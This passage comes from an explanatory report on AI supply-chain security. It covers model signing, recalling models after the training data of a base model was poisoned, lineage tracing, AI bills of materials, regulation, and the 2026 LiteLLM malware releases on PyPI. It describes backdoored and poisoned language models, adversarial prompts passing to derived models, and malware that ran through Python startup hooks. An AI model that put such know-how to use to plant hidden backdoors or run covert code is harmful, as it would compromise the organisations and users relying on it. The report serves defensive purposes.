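This four-page position paper includes an evaluation plan but no results. Tan and colleagues intend to measure the delay per artifact, how many harmless artifacts the gate quarantines and how often staff ask for exceptions. The number of exceptions may determine whether the idea works. If most public models lack signed claims, a strict gate would quarantine most of what staff want to use, and staff would soon learn to approve exceptions without reading them. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the gate also can't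 detect a well-hidden backdoor in the weights.

### The case for signing every model

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that attackers are already exploiting the open-model supply chain and that publishers should start signing their models now. They compare a model's training data to a program's dependencies, the training run to a build, and the model hub to a package index, and find known attacks at most of these points. In one case, researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, some of which would have let a thief upload models under the owner's name.

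The paper presents signing as a way to detect such attacks rather than stop them, because security specialists have failed for decades to eliminate malware and deception. The precedent is the web, where browsers rely on certificate authorities to confirm which site they have reached. After an intruder broke into the authority DigiNotar in 2011, the industry began to record new certificates in public logs, where site owners can spot any they never requested. A log of model signatures would similarly let laboratories spot signatures they never authorized, and let users check that they have received the same version as everyone else rather than one made specially for them.

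Meiklejohn and colleagues also propose a way to check a laboratory's statements about its training data. The laboratory publishes a short value computed from the whole dataset. It can later prove that a particular document was or wasn't in that dataset, without revealing the rest. In their tests, computing the value for 100 million items took 96 seconds. The published value doesn't prove that the laboratory actually trained on that dataset. Proving that would require verifying the training itself, which no current method can do for large models at a reasonable cost.

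Kalu and Davis (2025) argue in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that signatures are useful even if registries such as Hugging Face improve their own security. Files often pass through mirrors, company caches and disks carried into offline networks, where the registry's controls no longer apply but a signature stays with the files. The argument rests on a model of who has to trust whom, without measurements, but it fits the insurance firm, which keeps internal copies.

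The firm's own list of hashes works equally well wherever the files are copied, and it is enough for files the firm has already tested. A signature is most useful for a first download or a new version, when the firm has nothing to compare the files with.

### What checking costs

Another objection is the time signing takes. Nearly all of it goes to hashing, because the signature covers only the short manifest. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed a 14-gigabyte model, about the size of the firm's, in 1.4 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The largest model they tried, at 2,276 gigabytes, took 32 minutes. Verification added about six milliseconds to the hashing time. A file much larger than the machine's memory takes disproportionately long because the machine has to read it from disk.

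Servers that download their model at every start can hash it as it arrives. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that this added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while reading the model again after the download to hash it added up to 53%. A delay that large could lead an operations team to turn the check off.

A check at download time doesn't detect later changes to the files. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a system that verifies the weights once they are in the graphics card's memory. It divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many blocks at once. It then combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, and compares that hash with the signed value. Weights that an intruder altered on the firm's disk after the download would fail this check.

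Gan and Ghodsi report that Sentry's fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor. The 269-fold figure is for SHA3, a hash method that most processors run slowly. Most processors have special instructions for SHA-256, and with that method Sentry was at most 30 times as fast in the main tests. For an 8.6-gigabyte model, the fastest version needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory, while a simpler version that first gathers the weights in one place doubled memory use. Creating a signature took about 9 milliseconds.

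Much of Sentry's speedup probably comes from the choice of comparison. The ordinary processor processed the data sequentially and took up to 26 seconds for the 8.6-gigabyte model. Meiklejohn and colleagues split files into pieces and hashed 48 gigabytes in under two seconds without a graphics card, although on a very powerful machine. Sentry's more distinctive advantage is that it checks the weights just before use.

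Sentry works only on NVIDIA cards, and the largest model in the tests had 1.6 billion weights, while the firm's model has 27 billion. Because Sentry hashes the weights in memory, it would miss a changed chat template, so the firm would still need an ordinary check of the other files.

### Few models carry a signature

Few publishers sign their models, and whether they do seems to depend more on the registry's rules than on cost or the quality of the signing tool. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign each upload with a personal key, but studies from 2023 and 2024, cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues, found that fewer than 2% of models used this. The figure is old and doesn't count OMS signatures. Python's package index also saw little use of optional signatures and dropped them, partly because users couldn't verify many of them. Maven Central, the main index for Java, requires signatures,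 so its packages have them.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025 and says it was the first major model hub to do so. Google worked with the OMS developers to add signing to Kaggle, which it owns, and HiddenLayer described that work as a prototype in 2025. On Hugging Face, each publisher decides whether to sign its models. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental. NVIDIA's agreement to buy Hugging Face could extend its practice to a much larger hub, though requiring signatures from millions of volunteers would be far harder than requiring them for its own models.

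CoSAI divides adoption into three maturity levels:

| Level | What the publisher does | What the firm could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | Signs the finished model | Who released these exact files |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Links the signature to those of the models and datasets it used | Which signed original a modified model claims to come from |
| 3. Structured attestations and policy integration | Adds signed details of training and testing in a standard form | Whether the model meets the firm's rules, automatically |

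NVIDIA's signatures in NGC are at level 1. The volunteer's compressed model would need level 2, because a converted copy loses the laboratory's signature.

### Few users check

Evidence on signature verification is indirect because researchers can count the signatures on a hub but cannot observe the checks that users run on their own machines. Kliukovkin writes that verification remains a manual step when companies deploy models. Red Hat sells a tool that adds the check automatically on Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, but operators have to mark each deployment they want it to cover. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe, a widely used model-serving platform, verify signatures when it downloads the weights. The proposal was still under review in July 2026.

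Until such checks run by default, signing mainly protects organisations that already take security seriously. Model hubs could help by verifying signatures at upload and showing the signer's name, as Sigstore suggests. Users who relied on the displayed name would be trusting the hub again. However, the display would still expose a thief who had stolen a publisher's upload password but could not sign as that publisher.

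### When the publisher signs a bad file

The most serious limit of signatures is that a compromised publisher can sign malicious files. In 2020, attackers inserted code into the build system of SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, and the company signed the result and shipped it to customers. The attackers didn't need the signing key because SolarWinds' own process signed their code, although CoSAI cites the case as an example of the danger of leaked keys. Short-lived certificates wouldn't have prevented the attack. The same kind of attack can happen wherever a release pipeline signs its output automatically.

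Provenance helps if the attacker has stolen upload credentials but can't run the official pipeline, because the fake lacks the pipeline's attestation. In March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to upload malicious versions of LiteLLM, the firm's gateway library, without going through its release pipeline. If the attacker controls the pipeline, a harmful model can have a completely accurate attestation.

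Signatures are more useful once someone has discovered such an attack. The manifest identifies the affected files by hash, so the firm can search its servers for them the same day. The public log shows what else the same identity signed and when.

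## Lineage, bills of materials and the rules that require them

A search by hash finds only exact copies of a bad file. If the laboratory's original model turned out to contain a backdoor, the insurance firm could search its servers for the original's hash, find nothing and wrongly conclude that its compressed copy was unaffected.

To avoid this mistake, the firm needs to know its model's lineage, the chain of earlier models it was built from. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, counts a model as derived if it was made by further training, quantising or merging another model's weights. A model that only shares another's architecture or code doesn't count.

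### From the base model to the deployed file

A chain can include these steps, though few models go through all of them and the order varies:

1. **Base model.** A laboratory trains a model from scratch on a large collection of text.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The laboratory or someone else trains it further, for example to hold a conversation.
3. **Adapter.** A team trains an add-on like the firm's, which it can keep as a separate file or add into the main weights.
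4. **Merge.** Someone combines the weights of two or more related models, often by averaging them.
5. **Quantised conversion.** Someone compresses the weights, as the volunteer did.

Every step, including conversion, breaks the match with the parent's hash and signature, but the new file may still behave much like the old one. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B with the original using cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for nearly proportional sets of numbers and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The copy scored 0.998, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

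Flaws can therefore pass from parent to child. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites earlier research on adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. That research found that prompts developed on a base model worked better against its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed on unrelated models. A backdoor may survive fine-tuning or fade, and a later step can introduce a new one. A flaw in the parent is a reason to withdraw or test the child, but it doesn't prove that the child is flawed.

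### Working through a recall

Suppose the laboratory announces that someone poisoned the training data of its base model. It publishes the affected revision and the hash of the weights. The firm has six items in its records, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Item | File hash | Recorded parent | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived copy of the base model | 41d0… | None | Backup storage |
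| Volunteer's compressed chat model | 9b72… | Laboratory's chat model | Customer assistant |
| Insurance adapter | e05a… | Laboratory's chat model | Customer assistant |
| Claims summariser, a merge | 66f1… | Laboratory's chat model; a medical fine-tune | Claims department |
| Message sorter | 2ad8… | An older, unrelated classifier | Mail server |
| Translation model | f41b… | Unknown | Test server |

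A search for the published hash, 41d0…, finds only the archived copy, which isn't in use. A search for items whose parent is the base model finds nothing, because they are linked to it through the laboratory's chat model, which the firm never kept a copy of. The records therefore need an entry for every ancestor, including those the firm doesn't run. Once an entry records that the chat model comes from the base model, a second search finds the compressed model, the adapter and the summariser.

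*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) describes the same kind of search on Hugging Face, in the opposite direction. The search started with 3,988 models, moved to the base models and datasets that each one named, and continued from those until nothing new appeared.

The firm should then stop using the compressed model and the summariser until it has tested or replaced them. The adapter may be free of the backdoor, but it works only with the model the team trained it for, so a new chat model will probably need a new adapter. The firm can keep running the message sorter, but it must investigate the translation model before clearing it.

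This recall depends on a few recorded fields:

- The exact identity of each model, including its revision. A name alone won't do if the laboratory poisoned one revision and not the next.
- The file's hash and the method used to compute it.
- Every parent, identified just as exactly, and the step that led from parent to child.
- The servers, container images and backups that hold the file, and the person responsible for it.
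- An explicit "unknown" where nobody knows the answer, so that a blank doesn't look like "no parent".

The firm also needs to know how each file was made. Repairing a base model doesn't repair the models derived from it, so someone has to repeat the fine-tuning, merging and conversion. The study of popular GGUF repositories found that publishers rarely record enough to repeat even the conversion.

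### When nobody recorded the parent

Hugging Face has a `base_model` field for naming the model that another was derived from, but publishers don't have to fill it in and nobody verifies what they write. Of the 1,922,385 models covered in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 29.6% had the field and 7.1% named their training datasets. Some of the models without the field weren't derived from another model, so the disclosure rate among derived models is higher than 29.6%.

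A model's declared parent can also be false. Bin Adil and Aamir mention Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely a copy of another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Volunteers had to investigate to uncover the copying.

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced lineage beyond the immediate parent. In the firm's recall, someone who checked only the immediate parent would find the chat model and miss the poisoned base. The survey was small, and the true shares could be lower because the people who answered may care more about these questions than most.

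If the records are missing, a model's weights can provide evidence of its lineage. The modelDNA tool reads blocks of numbers from the same positions in each model and compares them with samples from 37 well-known base models. For a model with 7 billion weights, it downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes, which takes around two minutes.

The tool can also estimate what went into a merge. Let *y* be the numbers sampled from the merged model and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on the numbers from the same positions in its possible parents. For most merging methods,

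*y* ≈ *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + …, where the shares *a*₁, *a*₂, … add up to 1.

If the firm's summariser were 60% chat model and 40% medical model, *a*₁ would be 0.6 and *a*₂ would be 0.4. An ordinary fit can't distinguish the parents, because they come from the same base and are almost identical. The tool therefore first subtracts the base from every model, leaving only the change that each round of fine-tuning made. Those changes usually have little in common. In one test on a public merge, the estimated shares were within 0.011 of the published ones.

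Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 real models with documented origins, comparing each with eight possible parents. It identified the right parent in all 13 cases where the candidates included one, and raised no false alarms on the other 107 pairs. By the rule of thumb used earlier for scanners, the actual false alarm rate could still be almost 3%. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports similarly perfect separation of related and unrelated models with a different method, though mostly on small models. That method also correctly classified ten public LLaMA-2 models, three related and seven unrelated.

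These results are good enough for the firm to check its translation model against the poisoned base. A match would be strong evidence that the model derives from that base, but a failure to match would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because research has shown that people can alter weights to defeat such fingerprints. Neither method can detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an old one's answers. The new model has its own weights but may have learned some of the same bad behaviour.

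### Three documents that are easy to confuse

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components. One for ordinary software, often called an SBOM, lists packages and their versions. One for AI, often called an AIBOM, also lists models and datasets.

In a model card, the maker describes what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. The card is usually a web page written for people to read. A vulnerability notice covers a particular flaw and the products it affects. In one common format, VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), a supplier can state that a product is affected, not affected, fixed or still under investigation.

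In the recall, the laboratory's announcement is the vulnerability notice, and the bill of materials shows the firm where it has the affected model. The chat model's card might report good performance on insurance questions, but that would not help the firm find the affected model. The notice changes as the investigation proceeds, while the bill of materials for a given release should change only if someone corrects it or learns more about what the release contains.

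### The fields in SPDX and CycloneDX

Two formats for bills of materials are in wide use. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation, and version 3.0.1 (2024) covers AI models and datasets as well as software. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. They store much the same information under different names.

| Information | SPDX 3.0.1 | CycloneDX | Use in a recall |
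|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of component | `AIPackage` | `type`: `machine-learning-model` | Lists every model |
| Name and version | `name`, `packageVersion` | `name`, `version` | Identifies the affected release |
| Standard identifier | `packageUrl` | `purl` | Matches names across tools |
| File hash | `verifiedUsing` | `hashes` | Finds exact copies |
| Parent model | `descendantOf` relationship | `pedigree`, under `ancestors` | Finds derived copies |
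| Supplier | `suppliedBy` | `supplier` | Shows whom to contact |
| Training data | `trainedOn` relationship | `datasets` in the model card section, or a component of type `data` | Finds models trained on a poisoned dataset |
| Training method | `informationAboutTraining`, `hyperparameter` | `modelParameters` | Helps to rebuild the model |
| Test results | `metric` | `quantitativeAnalysis` | Little |
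| Limits and risks | `limitation`, `safetyRiskAssessment` | `considerations` | Little |
| Licence | `hasConcludedLicense` relationship | `licenses` | None |

CycloneDX has a `modelCard` section for the parameters, test results and considerations listed in the table. A bill of materials can therefore include the maker's claims about a model, but including them doesn't verify them.

The two most useful fields for a recall, the hash and the parent model, are optional in SPDX 3.0. According to nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a summary of the format, an AI package must have a supplier, download location, version, purpose and release date. SPDX's own rules for AI also require a licence. A firm can therefore have a valid bill of materials and still be unable to use it to find any of its affected models.

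Publishers should record the parent model in the relationship fields rather than in `informationAboutTraining`. SPDX's description of `informationAboutTraining` includes fine-tuning among its examples, so a publisher could mention the parent there. But the field is free text, and a program searching thousands of bills might not be able to interpret a sentence that a person could, such as "we started from the laboratory's chat model".

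### How complete and accurate the bills are

Erfan and colleagues generated CycloneDX bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a free OWASP tool that collects whatever information the model's page provides and scores the result out of 100. The average was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

| Field | Share of bills that had it |
|---|---|
| Name, type, version, identifier | 100% |
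| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to source code | 58.7% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

Almost every bill of materials had a description, but only 211 had one that was more than placeholder text. A check only for filled-in fields would have passed nearly every bill.

The tool probably caused some of the gaps. All 97,940 bills lacked intended use, ethical considerations and training information, even though many model cards discuss them. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may have affected the results. The score also doesn't measure readiness for a recall, because the fields they report don't include a parent model or a file hash.

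The share of models with declared datasets is much higher here than the 7.1% in the audit of 1.9 million models. The download threshold probably explains the difference, since people who publish popular models have more reason to document them.

For other people's models, automatic tools can fill in only what someone has published. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports that in a 2024 trial at a large multinational software company, public web pages and interfaces supplied 40% of the fields for such models. Writing a bill of materials for one's own model is easier. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that records a training run as it happens and has a small language model write the text fields. Across eight projects, the tool's developers rated 59% of 124 fields as free of errors and another 32% as having minor omissions. This was a small self-assessment, but the approach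 would suit the firm's adapter because the data team controls the whole training run.

Bills of materials for ordinary software, which have been around for much longer, also often contain errors. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that the tool gh-sbom got the package version right 66.6% of the time on a set of Python projects with known contents. With one version in three wrong, a search for a vulnerable release would miss some systems and flag others needlessly. In *Beyond Compliance* (2026), GitHub's tool listed more Python and Java components than Microsoft's, but Microsoft's list was more accurate and missed fewer real components.

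The firm should test its bill of materials before an incident. It could pick a model that it knows is running, suppose that the model's grandparent (the model its parent was derived from) is compromised, and check whether the records lead from the grandparent to the server running the chosen model.

### Models that stay after their purpose has gone

A bill of materials also goes out of date as a project changes. In the open-source projects that Banyongrakkul and colleagues studied, models changed less often than libraries but tended to accumulate. Of the 1,426 model changes, 89% were additions, 8% removals and 3% replacements. When a project's use of models grew, it typically doubled.

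These figures slightly overstate the build-up because the researchers counted each place where the code loads a model, so reusing a model counts as an addition. Of the 328 changes for which developers gave a reason, about a third concerned gaps in testing or evaluation, and a forgotten test model is less dangerous than one that answers customers. Still, removals were rare, and developers documented only 17% of them, so someone reading a project's history would often have trouble telling whether an old model was still in use.

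A model can become stale because nobody needs it but a server still loads it or keeps a copy, or because people still use it after its publisher has released a better version. Library version numbers make the second case easy to spot, and version updates made up 39% of the library changes in the study. Banyongrakkul and colleagues couldn't count the equivalent for models, because only 86 of the 539 models they found had any sign of a version in the name. They also cite earlier research in which only 12% of projects specified a revision. In the other projects, the code doesn't show which version of the model was running on a given day.

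Even the publisher's own Hugging Face page may lag behind its GitHub repository. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their GitHub repositories* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) covers 325 families of models that their makers develop on GitHub and distribute on Hugging Face. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.8 days to appear on Hugging Face, and some never did. The average is a rough guide because the study compared the timing of similar kinds of change without tracing individual fixes. A firm that watches only the Hugging Face page could miss a correction to the code or settings.

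Banyongrakkul and colleagues suggest that projects keep an inventory of active models that lists each one's role and test history. The firm could add an owner and a review date, then compare the list with its server logs a few times a year. It loses little by deleting a model that no server has loaded in six months if it keeps the model's entry in the records. The entry is useful because a later recall may concern answers the model gave while it was running.

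### Binding law and official advice

Governments have published a good deal about these records, but most of it is voluntary.

| Document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (2024) | Law for manufacturers of digital products | A software bill of materials in the technical documentation |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Law, mainly for providers of AI models and systems | Documentation of models and high-risk systems, with no bill of materials required by name |
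| NIST SP 800-218A (2024) | Advice | Provenance records for models, their components and their derivatives |
| G7 minimum elements for AI (May 2026) | Advice | Seven groups of information about an AI system |
| CISA and partners' minimum elements (July 2026) | Advice | A list of all software components, with hashes |

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring a bill of materials. It covers products with digital elements sold in the EU. The bill must list at least the top-level dependencies, those the product uses directly. Manufacturers must give it to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it. Under the Act as adopted, most duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to report a flaw after learning that attackers are exploiting it, which is hard to do without knowing which products contain the flawed part.

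The insurance firm probably isn't a manufacturer under this law, since it runs the assistant as part of its own service and doesn't sell it. The law probably doesn't cover the volunteer who compressed the model either, because it generally exempts free software published without a commercial purpose. The firm would benefit mostly when it buys software from companies that are covered.

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document how they built the model, inform companies that build on it and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for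 the original training, which is far more than a small insurance adapter needs.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires documentation of any pre-trained components from third parties and how the provider changed them, which is close to a lineage record. A system that sets prices for health insurance would be high-risk, but an assistant that answers questions about burst pipes would normally not be. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. A June briefing from the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), still describes parallel duties under the Act as binding "once in effect". A company that may be covered should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to it.

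The Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law for the financial sector, also places a more direct duty on insurers. Since January 2025, it has required them to document their IT and its dependencies and to keep a register of contracts with technology suppliers. The law doesn't mention model lineage, but an insurer would struggle to justify leaving its customer assistant out of that documentation.

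The voluntary documents are more specific. NIST, the US standards agency, published SP 800-218A in July 2024 as an AI supplement to its guide to secure software development. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) gives more detail on the contents of a bill of materials, which it divides into seven groups: the bill itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The model group includes an identifier, version, producer, hash and licence.

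The G7's model fields cover lineage only as part of the model description, along with capabilities and limitations, so it could end up as a sentence that no program can search. But the fields about the bill itself include a dependency relationship, which can record that one component "is largely derived from" another. A firm that asks suppliers for a G7-style bill should ask them to record the parent model there.

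The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote its guidance for ordinary software, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, with the National Security Agency, the FBI and 15 agencies from other countries. It calls for a bill to list all components, however deep in the chain, while the Cyber Resilience Act requires only the top level. It also asks authors to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. But a bill may leave out files that aren't code, which on a strict reading could include the weights and the adapter. CISA applies the same minimum to AI software and adds nothing specific to AI, so the firm needs the G7 list as well.

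Neither document creates a legal duty, but a contract can. CISA advises organisations to address these points in any agreement under which they request or supply a bill of materials. The firm can do so in its contracts with the companies that sell it software and hosted models. It has no contract with the volunteer who compressed its chat model, so it has to write that part of the record itself.

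## Software libraries and tools around the model

The firm also has no contract with most of the people who wrote its software. Its engineer installed the gateway library, the serving engine and their dependencies from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python software, where anyone can publish. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 700 to 800 new projects a day.

The index's staff wrote that report after attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the firm's gateway library, in March 2026. Attackers did so again in October, by a different route, after LiteLLM had strengthened its defences. The two attacks are a good test of those defences because they hit the same software seven months apart.

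### From a version range to a set of packages

A Python project lists the packages it needs in a requirements file. Each line can give an exact version (`litellm==1.80.0`), a range (`litellm>=1.80`) or only a name. The installer, usually pip or a faster alternative called uv, turns this list into a set of packages:

1. It asks PyPI which versions of a package exist.
2. It picks the newest version in the permitted range.
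3. It reads that version's own list of dependencies, which has ranges of its own.
4. It repeats these steps for each dependency until nothing new appears. If two packages need incompatible versions of a third, it goes back and tries an older version of one of them.
5. It downloads and installs everything it has chosen.

A requirement such as `litellm>=1.80` can install different versions depending on when someone runs the installer. On 24 March, it installed version 1.82.6 at 10:38 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:53. The newer version contained a program that stole passwords and keys.

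FutureSearch, a company whose engineer flagged the malware, looked up all 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a dependency. Its *LiteLLM Hack* sorts them by the LiteLLM versions they accepted on the day of the attack.

| Accepted versions of LiteLLM | Packages | Could bring in the malware? |
|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 (12%) | Yes |
| Any version above a minimum | 1,388 (59%) | Yes |
| A range that included the malicious versions | 383 (16%) | Yes |
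| A range that ended below them | 74 (3%) | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 (9%) | No |

Accepting a wide range of dependency versions, as the 88% that could bring in the malware did, isn't necessarily careless. If every library required one exact version of each dependency, two libraries would often require different versions of the same dependency, and nobody could install them together. Library authors therefore have good reason to accept wide ranges, and whoever runs the finished application has to pin the exact versions.

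The table covers only packages that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency. Packages that depend on those packages were exposed too, and most of what a firm installs is indirect dependencies of this kind. For example, a single line in a requirements file for the serving engine vLLM installs well over a hundred packages, of which the engineer may be able to name only a few. If a system has 150 packages, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a malicious release in a given year, the probability of at least one malicious release that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 14%.

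### What a lockfile stops

A lockfile records the exact version, and usually the hash, of every package to be installed, including the transitive ones. One entry might look like this, with the hash shortened:

```
litellm==1.82.6 \
    --hash=sha256:164a3ef3e19f309e…
```

The installer then fetches only that version, computes the file's hash and stops if it differs from the recorded one. A server that started during the March attack with this entry in its lockfile would have installed 1.82.6 as usual.

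Many systems had no such protection. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute. PyPI compared this rate with downloads of the malicious versions and estimated that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was latest. The estimate is rough because it assumes a steady rate through the week, but FutureSearch's data are consistent with it. During the attack, a disproportionate share of safe-version downloads came from uv, which creates lockfiles by default, while a disproportionate share of malicious-version downloads came from pip.

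Unlike version numbers, hashes reveal whether someone altered a file in a company cache, on a mirror or on the way to the server. Many developers record their packages with `pip freeze`, which lists only names and versions, so its output doesn't give this protection.

A hash can't show that a release was harmless. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook points out that hashes would not have caught the March malware, because it was a regular upload to PyPI. If an engineer had created or refreshed a lockfile during the attack, the lockfile would have recorded the malicious version with its correct hash, and every later installation would have passed the check. Many teams have a bot that refreshes lockfiles, so someone needs to review its changes.

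A library's lockfile doesn't carry over to its users. The library's developers may test it with locked, safe versions, but anyone who installs it gets whatever its published version ranges allow. A lockfile also covers only the packages listed in it, not the operating system, the model weights or any tool that the build process downloads separately.

### When a package's code runs

Some malicious packages are harmless unless a program uses them. In May 2026, attackers published a version of `mistralai`, the Mistral laboratory's Python package, containing malicious code that ran only when a program imported the package. LiteLLM works with Mistral's models but never imports `mistralai`, so the attack didn't affect it.

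Code can also run during installation. Some packages arrive as source code that the installer has to build, and the build can run any program the author includes. The usual alternative is a wheel, a ready-built archive that the installer mostly unpacks. If a firm sets pip to accept only wheels, its machines skip the build step.

Wheels can still include files that Python runs every time it starts. Python reads files ending in `.pth` in its package folder. These files normally list other places to find packages, but Python executes any line that begins with `import`. It also loads `sitecustomize.py`, if there is one, which administrators use for local settings.

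Version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM used a `.pth` file, and the October malware used both methods. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that the October files ran whenever any Python program started, even one that never used LiteLLM. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same startup hooks. A nightly Python backup script on the insurance firm's server would have been enough to start the theft.

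An engineer who finds such a version should therefore assume it has run. Uninstalling it doesn't recover stolen keys and may leave behind programs it started. The firm has to replace every password and key the machine could reach, and preferably rebuild the machine.

### Honest flaws and malicious releases

A vulnerable dependency contains a mistake that an attacker can exploit, while a malicious one contains code that someone added to do harm. Security databases list both, sometimes in similar-looking notices, but firms need to respond to them in opposite ways. A vulnerable version may have been running for months and the remedy is a newer release, so the firm should update quickly. With a malicious release, the newest version is the danger, and firms that waited to update are safe.

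Serving engines have had many unintentional flaws. In late 2025, the vLLM project fixed one in version 0.11.1 that had affected releases since 0.10.2. These releases accepted prompts as tensors and loaded them with PyTorch. The flaw arose partly because PyTorch 2.8, a dependency of vLLM, had stopped checking one kind of tensor by default. A malformed prompt could therefore corrupt the server's memory, crash the server and perhaps run code on it.

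Another flaw, fixed in vLLM 0.14.1 in early 2026, let an attacker take over a server running a video model by sending it a specially made video. The main error was in a decoder from the video software FFmpeg, which came bundled with OpenCV, an image library that vLLM uses. vLLM's error messages made the attack easier by revealing where data was stored in memory. The insurance firm's text model would not have been exposed to this flaw.

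A third flaw, with the maximum severity score of 10, was in a vLLM add-on called Mooncake that lets several machines share work. The machines sent each other pickle data over network connections that accepted anyone, so an intruder who could reach a machine could run code on it. Vendors fixed similar mistakes in several other engines in 2025. Oligo Security investigated them and found that developers had copied the faulty code from one project to another. Copied lines don't appear in a lockfile or a bill of materials, so a firm can't find this kind of flaw by searching those records for the original project's name.

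The firm can reduce its exposure by putting the engine on a private network where only the gateway can reach it. But the gateway has flaws too. In April 2026 LiteLLM disclosed that an error in the code that checks users' keys let outsiders send commands to its database. The error affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. According to Penligent, a security vendor, the company Sysdig saw attackers trying to exploit it about 36 hours after the notice reached the main vulnerability feeds.

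A month earlier, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) had told users to avoid the March malware by pinning version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later release once the project had verified it. This was sound advice at the time, but 1.82.6 has the database flaw, so a firm that pinned it and never updated is still vulnerable.

The range of affected versions often helps distinguish malware from a security flaw. The March malware was in two versions, published 13 minutes apart, and reverting to the previous version was safe. The database flaw was present in many releases over a long period, and only a newer version fixed it.

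Security fixes have become more urgent because a public fix reveals the weakness it repairs. LiteLLM (2026) now assumes that attackers use AI models to find that weakness by reading each public release, and that attacks therefore begin when the release comes out rather than when the weakness is later announced. The project has started giving customers the most serious fixes privately before releasing them to the public.

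### March 2026: a stolen token

The March attack began with Trivy, a free security scanner that LiteLLM's automated build process used to search software for known flaws. According to Akamai, a cloud company, a criminal group called TeamPCP had exploited a badly configured workflow to steal an access token from the Trivy project. An access token is a secret string that lets a program act for an account without a password. Three weeks later, on 19 March, the group used the token to attack Trivy.

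When LiteLLM's build process ran the compromised scanner, the malware found a token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. The token let the attackers upload new versions directly, without touching LiteLLM's source code or release pipeline. Datadog Security Labs stresses that these were releases of the real project, not lookalikes. An engineer who installed one would have used the correct package name.

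The attackers published LiteLLM version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. The malware in 1.82.7 ran only if someone started LiteLLM's gateway, while the malware in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started. Both versions collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. People noticed the malware because a bug in 1.82.8 made it start copies of itself until the machine was overloaded, and without the bug it would probably have gone undetected for longer.

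Accounts of the scale differ. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 in two hours and 32 minutes, of which an hour and 19 minutes passed before the first report. The rates per minute are fairly similar, so the counts differ mostly because the sources disagree on how long the files were available. LiteLLM's notice also gives a shorter period, about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figures are probably better because it runs the index and wrote its report later. Neither count shows the number of victims, since one automated test system can download a package many times a day. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported an estimate that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

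Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the project built it from pinned packages. Customers who installed from the source code on GitHub were also unaffected, because that code was never compromised. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* notes that, for the same reason, a firm that reviewed only the GitHub repository would have seen nothing wrong.

### Trusted publishing

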